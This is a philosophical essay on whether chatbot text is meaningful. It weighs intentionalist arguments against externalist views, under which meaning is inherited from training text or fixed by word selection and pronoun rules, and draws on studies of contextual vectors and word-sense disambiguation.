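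In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most persuasive case, Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined the meaning even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

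The case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but it doesn't rule out that the context determines which kind of bat a sentence is about when no speaker's intention does. Similarly, a will overrides the legal rules for dividing an estate, but those rules determine who inherits when somebody dies without a will.

In another version, Sita can't tell which kind of bat it is, though she is sure that it is one or the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that it would be very strange for her simply to assert the sentence. That seems right, but a sentence can be strange to assert and still have a meaning.

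Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a case in which Sita doesn't choose the meaning. She overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The earlier speaker's intention fixes what she has reported, so Sita may not know the content of her own report. They think such uses are rare, but the case matters for chatbots because it means the producer of a sentence need not be the one who selects its meaning.

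Pronouns provide more evidence. In "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably", the word "he" probably refers to David, but the speaker could mean some other man whom everybody is watching. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that pronouns would still be ambiguous even if a chatbot, which can't point at anybody or look around the room, could only use them to refer to people already mentioned. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to Sita or Maya, which gives four readings. If Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see things far away, it is easy to take the glasses to be Sita's. They conclude that if nobody intends one of the readings, there is no fact about what the sentence means. Stone and Stojnić reject this explanation because they think rules of the language determine what pronouns refer to.

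Many words with only one dictionary meaning also depend on context. Suppose Sita says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. The average for his age is 102–109 cm, so the remark is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her intention determines which group he is being compared with. They expect the same to hold for "all", "might", "tasty" and many other words.

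Hattiangadi and Schoubye make one exception for "tall", whose meaning might not be indeterminate if the output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot prints "Malik is quite tall", the question seems to supply the comparison class. It's hard to see why a question couldn't settle the meaning of "bat" in the same way. Yet when a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, they deny that there is any fact about what "bat" means in the answer. They need a reason beyond ambiguity to defend that claim.

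They need one for another reason too. An output with two possible meanings is not obviously an output with none. Let P₁ be the proposition about the mammal and P₂ the one about the sports equipment, and suppose that nothing selects between them. Some philosophers would apply a method known as supervaluation:

- The output is true if @ belongs to both P₁ and P₂.
- It is false if @ belongs to neither.
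- Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

If the window is empty, a chatbot's "A bat is stuck in the window" is false on either meaning of "bat". Unresolved ambiguity would make some outputs neither true nor false, but it would leave others, including the one about Madrid, largely unaffected.

### From settling ambiguity to having any meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate this worry. Perhaps intentions only settle ambiguities, and some words have none to settle. They respond with a more general argument in four steps:

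1. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages would interpret them in different ways.
2. The conventions of a community give words their standing meanings. These conventions are arbitrary and change over time, as the history of "awful" shows.
3. A language serves communication only if speakers and listeners reliably arrive at the same interpretation.
4. A speaker's intention must determine which conventions govern her words on a given occasion.

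Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate step 4 with a speaker, Sita, who says "There is something in the boot". In Britain "boot" can mean the storage space at the back of a car, and in Canada it means footwear, so Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. She isn't free to mean whatever she likes. In Toronto she can't use "boot" for part of a car if she has no reason to think her Canadian listeners will understand her. But they conclude that no expression has a meaning on an occasion unless its user has beliefs about what it means in the language, an intention to express something, and beliefs about how other people, or her own future self, will interpret it.

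The first three steps establish that English words have meanings only because many people have had intentions and beliefs about one another. It doesn't follow that whoever or whatever produces a particular meaningful string must intend something by it. Similarly, people drive on the left in Britain because drivers there expect one another to, but a driverless car that keeps left is on the correct side whether or not it intends anything.

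Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the car falls under the British convention because it is in Britain. A string of letters isn't located in English in that way, so something has to connect it with English rather than with some other possible language. This demand is fair, and step 4 names one thing that could meet it. But the boot example is another case of ambiguity, and it supports step 4 only where two actual communities use a word differently, whereas no community uses "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to make a different claim.

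They might insist that merely possible languages count as rivals too. Sita's intention would then have to exclude infinitely many languages that she has never thought about. They say she can do this because she acquired concepts corresponding to English words when she learned the language. This explanation appeals to her history, which raises the question of whether a suitable history could connect a string with English even without an accompanying intention.

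Therefore, even if an intention is needed to settle an ambiguity, it doesn't follow that one is needed for an output to have any meaning at all. It would follow if only an intention could connect marks with a language, either directly or through a process that preserves what someone meant. That premise is a version of the token reading of Davidson's argument, and opponents of the need premise have no reason to grant it.

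### Intentions that nobody thinks about

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the attitudes required by the need premise to be implicit. Otherwise, the premise might also seem to require too much of people. As they agree, hardly anyone thinks about conventions while talking, and a child can use "dog" perfectly well without having the concept of a convention. On their account, a speaker's implicit beliefs about meaning consist in a system of internal concepts that match the expressions she understands. For the word "bat", Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the mammal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", the thought's causal role in producing that sentence is her implicit intention to communicate it.

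This standard is lower than Grice's, and it makes the truth of the lack premise depend partly on whether language models contain states that stand for things in the world, differ between the two kinds of bat, and explain what the models print.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that AI outputs mean nothing without intentions, and they start with the way software cuts text into pieces. A common method, byte-pair encoding, begins with single characters and repeatedly merges those that often occur together, so a list built from English is likely to include "ee" but not "aa". Many pieces are neither words nor meaningful parts of words, and they infer that the process discards information about which units have meanings. But human listeners also have to find the words in what they hear, so the way text is cut matters only if later processing fails to recover the words. In an example from Stone and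 Stojnić, the same sounds could be "I want a racket" or, from someone about to start a game of pool, "I want to rack it".

They also argue that developers train the same kind of network on images, proteins and brain scans, so nothing inside the network indicates that it is processing language. But nothing in a nerve impulse identifies it as coming from the eye or the ear, and people can still think about what they see and hear.

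Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from training is stronger. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and she recommends the F train to West 4th Street. She gives this answer because she believes that the train goes there and that the station is near the university. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which pieces tend to follow which, and that if it intends anything, it intends to predict a piece. Sita and the model did learn differently, but what a training procedure rewards doesn't fully determine what a system learns in order to get the reward. A schoolchild who studies only to pass a geography exam may still end up with beliefs about rivers. Whether models acquire anything comparable is an empirical question that can't be settled by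 looking at their training objective alone.

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots seem to lack communicative intentions, and their reasons also apply to later training with a reward model. Nothing guarantees that a reward model will consistently favour texts that convey a particular proposition. They imagine a flatterer who hears someone guess that P is right rather than Q. The flatterer says "Yes" whether or not the guess is correct, then adds "it's P" or "it's Q", whichever is true. Intentions also involve commitment. A person who intends to catch the 9.15 stops considering plans that would make her miss it, whereas a system that picks whatever scores highest may have no such commitment. Finally, the scores reflect the preferences of paid raters rather than the reader's beliefs. Grice's third condition is especially hard to apply, since it's unclear how a reward model could require readers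 to be convinced by recognising an intention. Stone and Stojnić don't think that newer models avoid the problem by writing out intermediate reasoning, because the same kind of reward still guides their output.

These reasons count mainly against AI systems having intentions of the kind Grice described. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, and a system could meet their conditions while failing Grice's. Their argument works only if a single standard for intentions makes both premises true, but the need premise is most plausible if the standard is low enough for small children to meet, while the lack premise is most plausible if it is demanding.

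Their remaining reason for doubting that the model means anything in particular is that the software picks each piece of text partly at random. It gives each possible next piece a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the model's score for that piece and *T* is the temperature, a number that engineers choose. Suppose that after "The capital of Spain is", the score is 5 for "Madrid" and 2 for "Barcelona". At a temperature of 1, "Madrid" is about 20 times as likely as "Barcelona". At 0.8, which is close to the values that Hattiangadi and Schoubye report as giving the best prose, it is about 43 times as likely, and at 2 only about 4.5 times. Sita also chooses freely among words, but all her options express what she believes, whereas the model's options here include a truth and a falsehood.

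If engineers set the temperature almost to zero, the software would nearly always take the piece of text with the highest score. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would hardly say that the model had gained an intention, so randomness can't be the main obstacle. Randomness matters most when incompatible continuations are about equally likely, because then nothing in the model before the draw explains why it made one claim and not the other.

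### Does "bat" get one vector?

A model represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that the letters of "bat" get the same vector whether the text is about mammals or sport, so nothing in the model could determine which kind of bat an output is about.

This is true of the vector with which the model begins, but the model then changes it. Let *i* be the position of a piece in the text, and let *v*ₖ(*i*) be its vector after *k* layers of processing. Leaving out some details, the calculation is:

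*v*₀(*i*) = the stored vector for the piece at position *i*

*v*ₖ(*i*) = *v*ₖ₋₁(*i*) + an adjustment computed from *v*ₖ₋₁(1), …, *v*ₖ₋₁(*i*)

The initial vector for "bat" is the same in "The cricketer oiled his bat" and "Out of the cave flew a bat". The vectors differ from the first layer on because the adjustments draw on "cricketer" in one sentence and "cave" in the other. Researchers call the adjusted vectors contextual vectors. In Stone and Stojnić's example, training improves prediction by moving the contextual vector for "racket" in one direction when nearby words include "tennis" and "serve", and in another when they include "din" and "banging".

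Most chatbots process text from left to right, so later words can't affect the vector at an earlier position. If "A bat is stuck in the window" came at the start of a text, the only context for the vector at "bat" would be the word "A". In a conversation, the user's question comes first and usually provides more context.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) directly tested what contextual vectors do. They examined three models with between 117 million and 32 billion adjustable values, all older than the chatbots now in wide use. They put each ambiguous word in two sentences, such as one about a grizzly bear and one about a woman who couldn't bear her grief. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences, and the researchers edited them. In all three models, the word's two vectors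 grew further apart up to the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the predictions about the next piece of text kept diverging.

Scott and his co-authors then replaced the vector in one sentence with the corresponding vector from the other. When they did this in the early layers, an average of 23% to 41% of the ten most likely next pieces matched those for the sentence that supplied the vector, depending on the model and the kind of ambiguity. In the late layers, 93% to 97% matched. The difference between contextual vectors therefore affects what the model predicts.

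It's less certain that the difference reflects the sense of the word. The sentences in a pair also differ in their other words, which could change the vector even if the ambiguous word kept its meaning. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller differences. But reordered sentences contain the same words, so this control doesn't test the effect of changing the other words. A better control would compare a word used in the same sense in two sentences with very different surrounding words.

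Tests of how well models handle word senses avoid some of this uncertainty. *Inspicio* (2026) summarises several of them, including a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues. In that study, the best general models, including the now old GPT-4o, came close to systems built for identifying word senses but still did worse than expert human annotators. Larger models tended to do better, but even the strongest made mistakes with rare senses and subtle contexts. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) concerns the harder task of sorting a word's uses into senses without a list of senses to choose from. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that models account less well for a word's different senses when they write definitions in simplified language.

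Stone and Stojnić support their claim that models distinguish fine-grained word senses by citing 2019 and 2021 studies of BERT, an earlier model that reads words on both sides of a gap and was not designed to hold a conversation. The newer work supports the claim better, but it also shows more exceptions than they mention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's question is about words that a model prints, but almost all of this evidence concerns words that researchers gave to a model. Before a model prints "bat", it uses the contextual vector at the previous position to calculate a score for every possible next piece. "Bat" gets one score, rather than a separate score for each meaning. This is not an objection in itself, since Sita's two concepts also lead to a single spelling. A more relevant experiment would alter the vector just before the model printed "bat" and check whether the text that followed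 switched from wings to wickets.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the model had an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a vector tracks patterns in text, not bats, even if it differs between talk of caves and talk of cricket, and that any set of vectors still permits infinitely many interpretations. But they would then give up the claim that the model treats both kinds of bat alike, and rely instead on the general point that nothing in a system means anything until something connects it with the world. That point applies to brain states as well.

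### Three claims that can't all be true

Stone and Stojnić sum up the dispute in three claims:

1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Chatbot text is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Claims 2 and 3 together are roughly Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, and they entail that claim 1 is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this and hold that readers merely pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text. According to Stone and Stojnić, Emily Bender and her colleagues, known for calling language models "stochastic parrots", take a similar position. Anyone who rejects claim 1 has to redescribe many ordinary complaints. Instead of saying that ChatGPT had misquoted her essays, Guinzburg would have to say that it printed strings that readers tend to take for inaccurate quotations. The redescription is awkward, but that doesn't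 show it is wrong.

Stone and Stojnić reject claim 2 because they think the history of words and the conventions of a language are enough for meaning. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject claim 3 and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Mandelkern and Linzen are harder to classify. They think belonging to a linguistic community is what matters for reference. They add that if belonging requires any intention, it must be a very slight one, and that they know of no clear argument that language models can't have it.

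Claim 2 is also narrower than the need premise, because it requires the intentions to be the chatbot's own. Someone can agree with Grice that meaning depends on intentions, deny that chatbots have any, and still call the sentence about Madrid true if other people's intentions can give it meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* looks for those intentions in the people who designed the system.

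## Meaning inherited from the people who wrote the training text

The people who wrote a model's training text meant something by their words, and several philosophers think that a chatbot's words keep the meanings that these writers and earlier speakers gave them. On this view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has a meaning when a chatbot prints it, even if nobody intends anything by it at the time. "Madrid" refers to a city because of how people have used the name, and the chatbot got the name from them.

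This view applies externalism, the thesis that meaning depends partly on causal and social facts outside the speaker's head. Externalists developed the thesis with human speakers in mind. A person who picks up a word usually belongs to the community that uses it and wants to use it as others do, but it isn't obvious that either is true of a chatbot.

### What Luke knows about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with an argument, which they reject, that a language model's word "apples" can't refer to apples. According to this argument, the model has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. It receives only strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for.

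They answer with the example of Luke, the logic student who sent the text message about Peano. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article, which wrongly stated that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke knows nothing else about him and couldn't tell him apart from Gödel. Luke's message still seems to be about Peano, and to be false. If "Peano" in the message referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell the story with a student called Lucy and agree that she refers to Peano.

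Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the name connects Luke with Peano. In Saul Kripke's simplified picture, somebody introduces a name for a person or thing, others learn it from the first users, and the name eventually reaches people who know almost nothing about that person or thing. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each population has been talking about.

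Speakers also rely on living experts, a practice Putnam called deference. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If someone like this points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

If this is right, the argument about apples overlooks the history of use behind the symbols in a model's training text. That history can fix what the symbols refer to whether or not the model has any access to it. To show how little contact with the world reference may need, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, linked to the outside only by a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people, they expect, would accept that Izzy has joined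 our speech community and refers to Peano. His case is a good reply to the view that reference requires sensory contact. But Izzy has a human mind and wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that something with no wants or intentions could refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that if a model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" traces back to Peano, then the model's use of the name refers to him. They count the ordinary way chatbots converse as some evidence of membership. Someone might object that members must be able to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that language models are well suited to learning such connections between words.

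Steffen Koch reaches a firmer conclusion in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), where he uses a causal theory of reference based on Kripke's to argue that models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference. Green's reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy "needlessly controversial" and proposes an alternative that draws on J. L. Austin's work. Koch has since defended the Kripkean account. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that human chains of communication extend to a model's uses of names. According to Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, a causal theorist has to explain why a word's link to the world isn't lost as the word passes from people who perceive things to other speakers, then into texts, and finally through statistical training.

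### A copier that composes new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to belong to any community. They examine the idea, which they credit to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. If so, a model can only pass meaning on, as the faulty photocopier did with the page about Shakespeare. But unlike a photocopier, a model often produces sentences that nobody has written.

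Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs. One picks each word by checking which words followed the previous 999 in its training text. With so much context to match, it will reproduce passages, like a photocopier. At the other extreme, a program ignores context and draws single words at random from the training text. Each word it prints still has its meaning, because the program copied it from that text. The program might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they judge that this string would mean nothing as a whole, since only chance put the words together.

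A program that picks each word based only on the previous one is closer to the borderline. It may print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". The program connects "plays" with "Shakespeare" only through the verb between them. Lederman and Mahowald think such a program's longer sentences probably have no meaning either.

What these programs fail to pass on is whatever binds meaningful words into a meaningful sentence. Lederman and Mahowald call it "glue". The program that turned a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564" took its glue from the grammar of the human sentence. Grammar alone isn't enough for a model that writes freely, because a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as with "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They therefore propose that a language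 model passes on intelligibility. They suggest a rough test for whether a machine passes on a property P:

- If the training text had P, would the output reliably have P?
- If the training text lacked P, would the output reliably lack P?

Language models seem to pass this test when P is intelligibility. They mostly produce text that makes sense, and a model trained on gibberish would surely produce gibberish. The words in a new sentence then get their meanings from the training text, and the sentence as a whole makes sense because the model is sensitive to the intelligibility of what people wrote. An intelligible sentence can still be false, such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023."

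This account also answers the objection that software cuts text into pieces that aren't words. Lederman and Mahowald point out that it doesn't matter which feature of the ink a photocopier responds to, as long as words reliably come out when words go in. Even a program trained on single letters could print meaningful words if its training made it sensitive to the way letters form words.

Inherited intelligibility may explain why an output is a sentence, but it often leaves open which proposition the sentence expresses. For example, "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" is intelligible in two ways, so a model could pass on intelligibility perfectly without anything settling whether Frank or the boy had the briefcase.

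### How people select words

Stone and Stojnić try to explain what settles this, beginning with how people produce speech. In most psychological models, a speaker starts with a message that is not yet in words. A concept in the message activates an entry in her mental lexicon, her store of words, and the activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog also activates "bark", "bone" and "cat". The process selects the most active entry, and later stages work out its grammatical form and sounds.

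A speaker can select the wrong word, as in "tennis bat" for "tennis racket", or select the right words and misplace their sounds, as in "fig beet" for "big feet". The woman who said "Rats belong to the family felidae" made an error of selection. If her intention had determined which word she produced, she would have produced "cats" with a very odd pronunciation, and her sentence would have been true. It was false, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that the selected entry determines the word, whatever the speaker intended.

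Causal history determines whether entries in different people's heads count as the same word. They do if they trace back, through the people each speaker learned the word from, to the same coining. "Racket" meaning a noise and "racket" meaning sports equipment are different words because the first goes back to a Middle English imitation of sound, while the second goes back through the names of French games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. Once somebody produces a word, it carries its conventional meaning, even if they don't further intend to use it in that sense.

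Stone and Stojnić can use this to explain Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best case, in which Sita mistakes a cricket bat for an animal. Her entry for the mammal produced the sentence, so she said something false, however her listeners understood her. Intention and selection agree in that case, so it can't show which of them matters. Slips are a better test because intention and selection differ in them, and people's judgments about slips favour selection.

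A language model also selects words, and its training connects them with words that people wrote. Stone and Stojnić think that if a model's internal states separate the two senses of "racket", it produces one English word and not the other. The evidence on word senses suggests that the states often do separate them. Stone and Stojnić allow for exceptions, because certain odd strings in a prompt can make a model misbehave, and some of the resulting output may contain no words.

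Defenders of inherited meaning need to explain why it doesn't matter that a person starts with a message when selecting words, while a chatbot may have no message. The woman's slip helps them, because her message was about cats and played no part in making "rats" mean rats. But she was still trying to say something, so an opponent can hold that selection produces words only as part of such an attempt.

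### The doctor with the stopped watch

Stone and Stojnić describe other cases in which a speaker's words mean something different from what the speaker intended. A doctor wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medication at six o'clock. His watch shows four, so he points at the room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. If the doctor's words had a meaning only when it matched what he wanted to communicate, the nurse would have had no instructions to follow.

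In another case, the doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to the nurse, who carries out a medical test on a patient. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to call this an illusion of meaning.

The watch case shows less than it seems to, because an intentionalist can build the content of the instruction from the doctor's smaller intentions to pick out the person in Room 9 and a time two hours away. The text message can't be explained this way, because the doctor never had a medical test in mind. But the verdict on the message is also less clear, since many people would say that the nurse misunderstood a message about a school test. In both cases, the words also come from someone with many intentions. The cases weaken the claim that a speaker's aims fix what his words mean, but something else has to fix the meaning when there are no aims.

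### Rules for pronouns

Stone and Stojnić propose that the rules of the language determine meaning, and they test this on pronouns, where speakers' intentions seem hardest to do without. On their account, a pronoun refers to the most prominent candidate that fits it, so "she" refers to the most prominent female person or animal. The rules of the language raise and lower each candidate's prominence as a conversation goes on.

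Some of these rules concern how a sentence relates to the one before it. If someone says, "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there", listeners take the second sentence to explain the first. If the second sentence were "He likes spinach", it would puzzle them, because they would look for an explanation and not find one. Linguists call these connections coherence relations, and the connection between two clauses can affect whom a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling. If the speaker is drawing a parallel between two things that happened to the same person, "him" is Stanley, because "Stanley" and "him" are both objects in their clauses.

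An intentionalist can explain this too. A speaker comparing what two people did to Stanley will naturally intend "him" to mean Stanley, and listeners will work that out. Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find the sentence defective and think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If they were only trying to work out what the speaker intended, they should easily have settled on Thatcher, since she is the only woman mentioned, English pronouns tend to favour the subject of the previous clause, and the sentence would make good sense about her. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence still seems mistaken even if the speaker immediately explains that he meant Thatcher. They conclude that a rule links the pronoun to the name in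 the matching position, and that listeners can't set the rule aside even when they know what the speaker meant.

The sentence improves with heavy stress on "her", but Stone and Stojnić say that the stress changes the relation between the clauses. The example is good evidence that a rule can override an intention, but it doesn't show that the rules always leave a single reading. The sentence about Phil and Stanley has two readings, one for each coherence relation, and Stone and Stojnić treat it as ambiguous between two underlying structures. Something must still determine which structure an output has.

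The same goes for "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", which Hattiangadi and Schoubye used to argue that only an intention could settle what the pronouns refer to. If the second sentence explains how Sita could see so far, Sita is wearing the glasses. The rules may assign the pronouns once the relation between the sentences is known, but they don't determine that relation. For a chatbot, one would need evidence that its processing distinguishes an explanation from a description, just as researchers have looked for evidence that it distinguishes word senses. Often the conversation leaves little doubt about what a phrase refers to. When Guinzburg asked ChatGPT for help with her essays and it printed "those pieces", her essays were the only pieces the phrase could refer to.

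### The intention to defer

On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name inherits its reference only if they intend to keep that reference. Someone who names their aardvark Napoleon has no such intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this point against what they call weak deference, the idea that a word has its conventional meaning merely because its user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it in that sense.

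Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark's owner has coined a new word with an old spelling. As evidence, they point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the pet in its second. The old name still refers to the emperor, so an intention isn't needed to keep its reference fixed.

Even as Kripke describes it, the case shows only that a person can break a chain by deciding to use a name differently, not that a chain breaks whenever nobody intends to continue it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye already make an exception for photocopies, so they would have to say that intentions are necessary to use a name but not to reproduce one, and then explain why a language model's output counts as use.

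Mandelkern and Linzen think that if reference requires an intention, it must be a slight one. They rule out an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. They also rule out explicit thoughts about one's speech community. That leaves an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Luke clearly has this intention, unlike ants, but they leave open whether a language model does.

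Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this implicit deference in terms of concepts. Lucy defers because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading the web page, can combine it with her other concepts, and tends to express it with the name "Peano". If she later gave the name to a pet aardvark, she would need a separate concept to talk about the aardvark. This is close to Stone and Stojnić's picture, in which entries in a mental lexicon have different histories. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a model has anything that could serve as the concept.

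Shared names cause a further difficulty. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name used by an AI system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the dominant source for that name is a famous boxer, Cappelen and Dever's proposal implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

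That is a good objection to any theory that gives each spelling a single history. But the name in the message about the credit score presumably came from the customer's question or the bank's records, and can be traced through them to the customer. Lederman and Mahowald already count both the prompt and the training text as human writing from which an output can inherit its meaning.

### A name with no history

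A name that a model invents has no earlier uses from which to inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It produced an account of "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though presumably nobody in the training text had called him that. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intended the name to stand for Robespierre, which would mean it does more than copy.

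Stone and Stojnić doubt that intention explains the reference. They hold that if a friend playing the same game tried to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the period, but misremembered and gave the facts of Robespierre's life, the friend's text would still be about Robespierre. It is reasonable to let the description determine whom "Marion Starlight" refers to, because the name has only the description that introduces it. Someone could object that the friend has said false things about Barras, just as Luke said something false about Peano, but Luke used a name whose history tied it to Peano.

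If the description determines what the invented name refers to, the name does depend on past speakers, but indirectly. "The French Revolution" and "the Committee of Public Safety" have long been in ordinary use, and together they identify a man for the new name to refer to. Lederman and Mahowald looked only for earlier uses of the name itself, so they left out this indirect dependence.

They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names the things in it. They hadn't established how reliably models could do this, but they expected success. Here the object is new as well as the name. Stone and Stojnić again imagine a human player, who draws a cockerel and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. They judge that "Ted" names the cockerel anyway. The existing meaning of "rooster"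 mostly explains why, but something must also connect the word with this drawing rather than another. The drawing's place in the conversation could make that connection, if the rules that govern pronouns also cover descriptions.

A defender of the copier theory could instead concede that invented names don't refer and keep the rest of the theory. Lederman and Mahowald mention this option but consider it a drawback, since the text about Marion Starlight certainly looks meaningful. The concession would affect few outputs, and it wouldn't affect the one about Madrid.

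### The same patterns with different meanings

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections concerns training. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights (the values adjusted during training) as a model trained on ours, and would respond to every prompt in the same way. They conclude that a model is sensitive only to patterns that normally accompany intelligibility, and not to intelligibility itself.

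The case doesn't do what Lederman and Mahowald's test requires, because the texts in English\* are intelligible to the people who speak it. The training text and the output are intelligible in both cases, and only their particular meaning changes. To vary intelligibility while keeping the patterns fixed, one would need a vast body of text that matched ours but that nobody had written, perhaps left by the wind in the sand. A model trained on it would print the same strings, and a defender of the copier would say that they meant nothing, since there was no meaning to inherit.

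Photocopies are also a problem for the objection. A page of English\* could match a page of English letter for letter. A photocopier would treat both alike and produce indistinguishable copies, but each copy would keep the meaning of its own original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies preserve meaning, and they add that a photograph of an ant's trail means no more than the trail does. So they already allow that the same process can produce the same marks with different meanings, or with none, depending on the source. The objection shows that the weights alone don't determine what an output means, and externalists have held the same view about brains since the Twin Earth thought experiment.

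Hattiangadi and Schoubye also present a dilemma about the word "intelligible". If it means only that somebody could understand a string under the conventions of some possible language, then any string qualifies, and the model has passed on nothing of interest. If it means that the reader's understanding matches the producer's, then a model's outputs are not intelligible, because the model has no communicative intention to match. The first half does not undermine Lederman and Mahowald's account, because there the words already have meanings from an actual language, and intelligibility only has to hold them together, not supply meaning by itself. The second half assumes that only the producer's intention could give a reader something to get right, which is the point in dispute.

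### Two women called Ann Lee

Suppose the inhabitants of two islands, Hale and Moor, speak English and have never heard of one another. By coincidence, they have written exactly the same texts. People on both islands call their home "the island". Each island has a baker named Ann Lee and a newsletter that reports, "Ann Lee was born in 1950." The report is true on Hale but false on Moor, where the baker was born in 1951. A clerk on Moor misread a certificate, and nobody has noticed.

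Developers now train one model on the texts from Hale and another on the texts from Moor, with the same procedure and starting values. The two models end up with identical weights. Somebody asks each model when Ann Lee was born, and both print "Ann Lee was born in 1950."

If the name inherits its reference from the people who wrote the training text, the two outputs differ in content. Let *o* be the printed sentence, and let *h* and *m* be the occasions on which the models from Hale and Moor print it. Then:

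C(*o*, *h*) = the set of worlds in which Hale's baker was born in 1950

C(*o*, *m*) = the set of worlds in which Moor's baker was born in 1950

The actual world @ belongs to C(*o*, *h*) but not to C(*o*, *m*), so the first output is true and the second is false. The weights and the wording of the question are the same in both cases, and we can suppose that the software's random choices are too. If those things together fixed the content, both outputs would express the same proposition and have the same truth value. On the inheritance view, then, nobody could work out what an output means just by examining the model. Similarly, a photograph of one identical twin shows her and not her sister, but nobody could tell which twin it shows from the image alone.

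Those who think intentions are necessary can reply that neither output says anything about anyone, and the example doesn't refute them. But they still have to explain what makes a person's words about one woman rather than another. Suppose a child on each island reads the newsletter and repeats the sentence to a visitor. The child on Hale says something true and the child on Moor says something false. Both children intend to talk about the woman the newsletter was about, and their thoughts may be alike in every way they could notice. The history of the name makes one intention concern Hale's baker and the other Moor's, so the history is needed even if an intention is too.

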